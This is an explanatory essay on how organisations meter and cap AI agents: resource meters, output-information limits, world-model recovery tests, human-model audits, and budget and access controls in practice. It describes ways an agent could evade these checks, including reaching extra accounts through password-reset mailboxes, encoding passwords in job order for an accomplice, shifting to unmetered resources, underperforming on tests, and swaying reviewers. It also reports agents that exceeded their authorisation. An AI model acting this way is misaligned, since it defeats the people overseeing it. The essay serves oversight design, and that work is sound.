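An energy meter is hard to avoid on the machine it covers, because every program needs electricity. The meter can't distinguish the scheduler's assigned jobs from an attempt to guess passwords, but the energy used by both counts towards the limit. A computation meter gives more detail. *Concordat* counts tool calls and tokens, the pieces of text a language model reads and writes. It also shortens the model's next reply if few tokens remain.

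Money covers the widest range of resources, since the meter records any purchase, including things nobody thought to list. But the meter needs correct prices, and *Concordat* doesn't include model prices, so the application that uses it has to enter the dollar charges. The laboratory also has to know about every account the agent can use. IT Brew's *AI agents with access to your bank account and credit card* (2026) reports that Mastercard, Visa and Google now let agents buy things for users. It quotes a technology executive who warns that people open permissions to solve one problem and then forget to close them.

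Access rights are easy to count, but the count can understate how many accounts an AI could reach. In Tom's Guide's *3 accounts you should think twice about letting an AI agent access*, the co-founder of an identity-security company warns that email is especially risky because other accounts use it for password resets. Suppose the laboratory gives the scheduler one mailbox, and 12 other accounts send their reset links there. The permissions list shows one account, but the scheduler could reach 13. If one of the 12 is another mailbox that receives reset links for five more accounts, the total is 18. To count them all, the laboratory needs a record of which accounts can be used to get into which others, and that record could be incomplete.

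Shared accounts also make attribution harder. Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority* explains that when an agent works through a shared administrator account, the log names the account but not the requester, so nobody can later tell who asked for the action.

### When the agent uses something else

If an agent faces a limit on one resource, it has a reason to use another that nobody meters. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) proposes adding human attention and risk to the usual budget for money and computing. Its rule for choosing a plan p is to maximise:

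expected value(p) − λ × cost(p) − μ × expected loss from failure(p) − ν × human attention(p)

The organisation decides the weights λ, μ and ν. Suppose the scheduler can finish its jobs by buying ten hours for 200 dollars, or by sending the operators 40 requests that each take three minutes to handle. The money meter records no cost for the second plan, but the requests take two hours of the operators' time. If the laboratory values that time at 60 dollars an hour, the requests cost 120 dollars and are the cheaper plan, but at 150 dollars an hour they cost 300 dollars and buying the ten hours is cheaper.

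Metering attention solves this problem once somebody has recognised that attention is a resource. The scheduler could then turn to a resource that has no meter, such as favours from other laboratories. Adding meters one at a time is like extending a list of resources, except that a meter usually takes more work to add than a list entry.

### A limit that holds in any ontology

A developer can limit the information in an agent's outputs without first deciding how to divide up the world. Let A be everything the agent sends out during some period, and let D be any description of the future. D could be the laboratory's accounts, a future value of queue credit, or a description in categories that no person has thought of. The information that A carries into D is:

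I(A; D) = H(A) − H(A | D)

H(A) is the entropy of the outputs, which measures in bits how uncertain an observer is about them in advance. H(A | D) is the uncertainty that remains once the observer knows D. It can't be negative, and entropy can't exceed the logarithm of the number of possibilities, so:

I(A; D) ≤ H(A) ≤ log₂(number of possible outputs)

Empowerment is the maximum of I(A; D). An agent limited to 1,000 bits of output has at most 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible outputs, so its empowerment can't exceed 1,000 bits in any ontology.

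Splitting outcomes therefore can't raise empowerment past this ceiling. If the scheduler can send only "yes" or "no", it has at most 1 bit of empowerment, even if a model divides the results into 1,000 states.

The ceiling still holds if the agent reads replies between its outputs. The agent can then react to chance events, so the relevant quantity is the information that its whole strategy carries into the future. But for any given series of chance events, the outputs can still select among at most 2¹⁰⁰⁰ futures.

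To apply the limit, the developer has to find every channel through which the agent can affect the world, including the timing of its messages. If the scheduler may send one yes-or-no message at any second within an hour, it has 2 × 3,600 = 7,200 possible outputs, or about 12.8 bits instead of 1. How heavily it loads each machine is another output if colleagues can see it, as they may be able to. The developer doesn't need an ontology of resources to apply the limit, but still has to draw the boundary around the agent correctly.

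The developer should also count the outputs the agent could send, rather than measure how varied its past outputs were, because an agent that has always sent the same message could later send a different one.

### What a few bits can do

The weakness of this limit is that bits measure how many alternatives the agent can choose among, not how much the choice matters. An approval takes one bit, whether it starts a two-hour job or accepts the provider's $5,000 credit.

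Useful work may also need more bits than dangerous actions do. There are about 2¹⁵⁹ ways to order 40 jobs, so the scheduler needs up to about 159 bits to send a full order for the night. A random password of eight letters and digits takes about 48 bits. A limit that lets the scheduler send the job order would also let it send three such passwords, and a limit of 1,000 bits would let it send three 256-bit keys.

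POWER has the same problem. If each output leads with certainty to a different end state, 10 bits let the agent choose among 1,024 end states. In the simple case where POWER is k/(k + 1), with k the number of end states the agent can choose among, 10 bits give a POWER above 0.999, so reducing the allowance from 1,000 bits to 10 would hardly change it.

A short command can also start an existing program that runs for months and sends millions of messages. The agent still contributed at most the command's length in information, because the rest came from the program and its surroundings.

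The laboratory could reduce this risk by restricting the form of the outputs. For example, its software could accept only a reordering of the 40 jobs, which would prevent the scheduler from typing a password into a login page. But an accomplice who could see the queue might still read a password from the order of the jobs. The laboratory would also have to decide which forms are harmless, and that decision would again depend on its own view of what counts as a resource. An output limit seems most useful for an agent that only has to give a few simple answers.

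### Recovering a world model from behaviour

A developer can also learn what an agent is able to predict by giving it choices, without looking inside it. The proof by Richens and colleagues, in *General agents contain world models*, that a capable agent's choices encode a world model includes a procedure for recovering the probability P that an action in a given state leads to a particular result:

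1. The tester picks the state, the action and the result. For example, the scheduler asks the provider for a discounted machine, and the result is that it gets one.
2. The tester gives the agent an either-or goal. Over m attempts, it must get the result either at most r times or more than r times.
3. The agent's first action shows which half of the goal it is pursuing.
4. The tester repeats this for different values of r and notes where the agent changes its choice.

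Suppose P is 0.3 and m is 10. The chance of getting a discounted machine at most twice is 38%, and the chance of getting one at most three times is 65%. A perfect planner would therefore aim for "more than r" when r is 2 and "at most r" when r is 3. The planner switches at r = 3, which gives an estimate for P of 3/10, or 0.3.

For agents that aren't perfect, the theorem limits the error in the estimate:

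error ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

Here n is the largest number of subgoals in the goals the agent can handle. On every such goal, the agent's success rate must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible rate. If P is 0.3, n is 101 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most 0.07. If P is 0.01, the error could be as large as about 0.015, which is more than P itself. The agent might therefore have learned nothing about a rare event, such as an operator granting administrator access once in 100 requests.

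Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the average error was still low and fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals. The method can't work on an agent that is competent only at goals about the next step, because such an agent can choose perfectly without revealing the probabilities.

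A later paper, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, shows that simpler questions are enough for agents that don't choose at random. The tester can ask whether the agent would rather aim for one success or for several failures in a row. If P is 0.3, three failures in a row have a probability of 0.343 and four have 0.240. A perfect planner would therefore choose three failures over one success, but one success over four failures. From these two choices alone, the tester can infer that P lies between about 0.276 and 0.318.

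### What the tester must already know

The procedure uses the same steps for every agent that meets its conditions, so the laboratory could repeat it after retraining the scheduler, whereas a probe may itself need retraining when the model changes. But the laboratory must already have the state variables, because the goals refer to them. To test what the scheduler has learned about dollars, the laboratory would need to give it goals such as "exceed 1,000 dollars on at most three of the next ten nights". The theorem applies only if the scheduler can successfully pursue a wide enough range of such goals. A scheduler trained only to finish jobs may not be able to, and then the theorem doesn't imply that it has learned anything about dollars.

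*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* extends the result to agents that see only part of the world, but this requirement remains. The goals still refer to the real underlying states, so an agent can achieve one without being able to tell that it has. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, it could perform perfectly without knowing the underlying world. The scheduler could then achieve every goal about its job list without tracking how much it spent.

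The method recovers probabilities, not the agent's own categories, because models with different latent variables can make identical predictions. Richens and colleagues also note that their theorem doesn't show how an agent uses its knowledge. If the tester assumes only that the agent acts consistently with its own beliefs, the method recovers those beliefs instead of the true probabilities.

Recovered beliefs could help a developer who suspects a particular loophole. If the scheduler's choices showed that it expected operators to grant nine out of ten requests, the laboratory would know that limiting purchased hours wasn't enough. However, the tester would need to have thought of operator requests. The estimate would also be unreliable if the agent deliberately did badly on the test goals, because it depends on the agent trying to achieve them.

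### Human models and independent audits

An audit may depend on human judgement, for example when people review whether the scheduler's requests were reasonable. Kumar and Garrabrant's *Thoughts on Human Models* explains why human models make such audits less independent, using the example of an AI that designs a city's transit system. If the AI has learned what people approve of, a design that convinces the reviewers may match their judgement better than it meets the city's needs.

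As an illustration, suppose 10 of 100 possible designs are good, and all 10 look good to reviewers. If the system has no human model, 9 of the 90 bad designs also look good by chance. A randomly chosen design that looks good then has a 10 in 19, or 53%, chance of being good. If the system has a human model and can make 45 of the bad designs look good, the chance falls to 10 in 55, or 18%.

Kumar and Garrabrant express this in terms of mutual information. A system that models people produces outputs that share more information with the judgement used to check them, so the check is less independent. They acknowledge that leaving out human models doesn't remove the problem. If developers reject each version that looks flawed and try again, they select for versions that fool them. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this pressure to be weaker, because developers select only when they replace a version,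 whereas a system with a human model can select for approval every time it produces an output.

The main reply is that a developer who excludes human models also gives up human oversight of the system's reasoning. Feedback on results can be largely independent of people. For instance, software can send the scheduler a count of finished jobs that reveals nothing about the operators. But feedback on reasoning reflects which steps people find acceptable, so the system is likely to learn from it how people judge. Without such feedback, training might produce good results through reasoning that nobody would have approved.

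Supporters of excluding human models can answer that it may be easier for auditors to tell whether a system is reasoning about people at all than whether it is doing so to help or to manipulate them. This argument is more convincing for a physics problem than for the scheduler, whose forecasts depend on whether operators will move its jobs. Kumar and Garrabrant note that even abstract tasks reveal something about the people who set them, and that modelling people may be the best way to perform some tasks. They don't regard their arguments as decisive.

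### Would such a system be harder to read?

A system trained without human text or feedback would have less reason to use human categories, so it could be harder to interpret. The evidence from AlphaZero is mixed, since the program developed familiar chess concepts without seeing human games but also developed patterns that researchers couldn't explain. A system that learned about a laboratory or a city, which lack the fixed rules and named pieces of chess, might diverge further from human concepts.

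A fair test would be to train two schedulers to the same level on the same task, one with human feedback on its reasoning and one without, and compare how accurately probes could read processor-hours and spending from each. If the scheduler trained without that feedback was harder to read, a developer who chose that method would get more independent audits of its results but weaker checks on its reasoning.

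A laboratory can check compliance with an electricity limit using a meter, which works equally well on a system that nobody can interpret. The system can't change the reading by persuading people, but people still decide whose electricity it was, whether to approve an exception and what next month's limit will be. A system with a good model of human behaviour could influence those decisions.

### How organisations limit agents in practice

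AI agents exceeded their authorisation in 2026, and limits on deployed agents are still developing. *Agent Contracts* (2026) argues that existing agent protocols cover how agents connect and work together, but not how much they may consume. It describes a system from late 2025 in which two agents asked each other for clarification for eleven days before anyone noticed. The system had no budget limit, stopping rule or live cost monitoring. *Token Budgets* (2026) catalogues 63 incidents in which language-model agents overran their budgets.

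Many providers let customers set usage limits. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) calls such limits a quick but naïve fix, because an agent that reaches its limit mid-task wastes the tokens already used. Stopping an agent can also discard plans and knowledge it has built up. For this reason, *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* calls for mechanisms that predict usage and intervene before the budget runs out.

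Developers can also train agents to take a budget into account. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) tests this approach but concludes that a strict budget still requires a cutoff. Each agent in the study managed only one kind of resource at a time, and its definition stayed fixed throughout a task. The study therefore doesn't test whether an agent under a token limit would compensate by making more tool calls.

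Access limits usually follow the principle of least privilege, giving a user or program only the access it needs. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how to apply this principle when nobody can fully predict what an agent will need to do. Their draft, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), considers existing standards for identifying agents, delegating authority to them and recording their actions, but doesn't propose caps on spending or computing time. Galluzzo (2026) reports in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* that the draft received over 600 formal responses.

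Officials disagree about how much human supervision to require. In MeriTalk's *Agencies Urge AI Agent Access Limits, Weigh Human Oversight* (2026), a security lead at the US Department of Agriculture says AI agents should receive minimal privileges instead of inheriting an employee's. He doubts that agencies have the staff to keep a person involved at every step, while an adviser at Customs and Border Protection says a human must always be involved. An industry speaker recommends placing controls outside the model and giving the responsible employees a way to stop it.

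Organisations also use meters as alarms. IT Brew's *7 tried-and-true controls for agentic AI* reports that security tools monitor for signs such as unexpectedly heavy computing use. Such monitoring could detect a scheduler that had started 50 helpers, but probably not one that had used a single password.

Narrower approvals could help with passwords and other small but powerful items. Biometric Update recommends that each approval name the agent, the user, the item and one permitted action, and expire if unused. For riskier requests, the user should confirm with something the agent can't produce, such as a passkey or a fingerprint. One bit of approval would then give the scheduler access to a single dashboard, not to everything an administrator can reach. The organisation still has to name the dashboard as a separate item before anyone can approve access to it.
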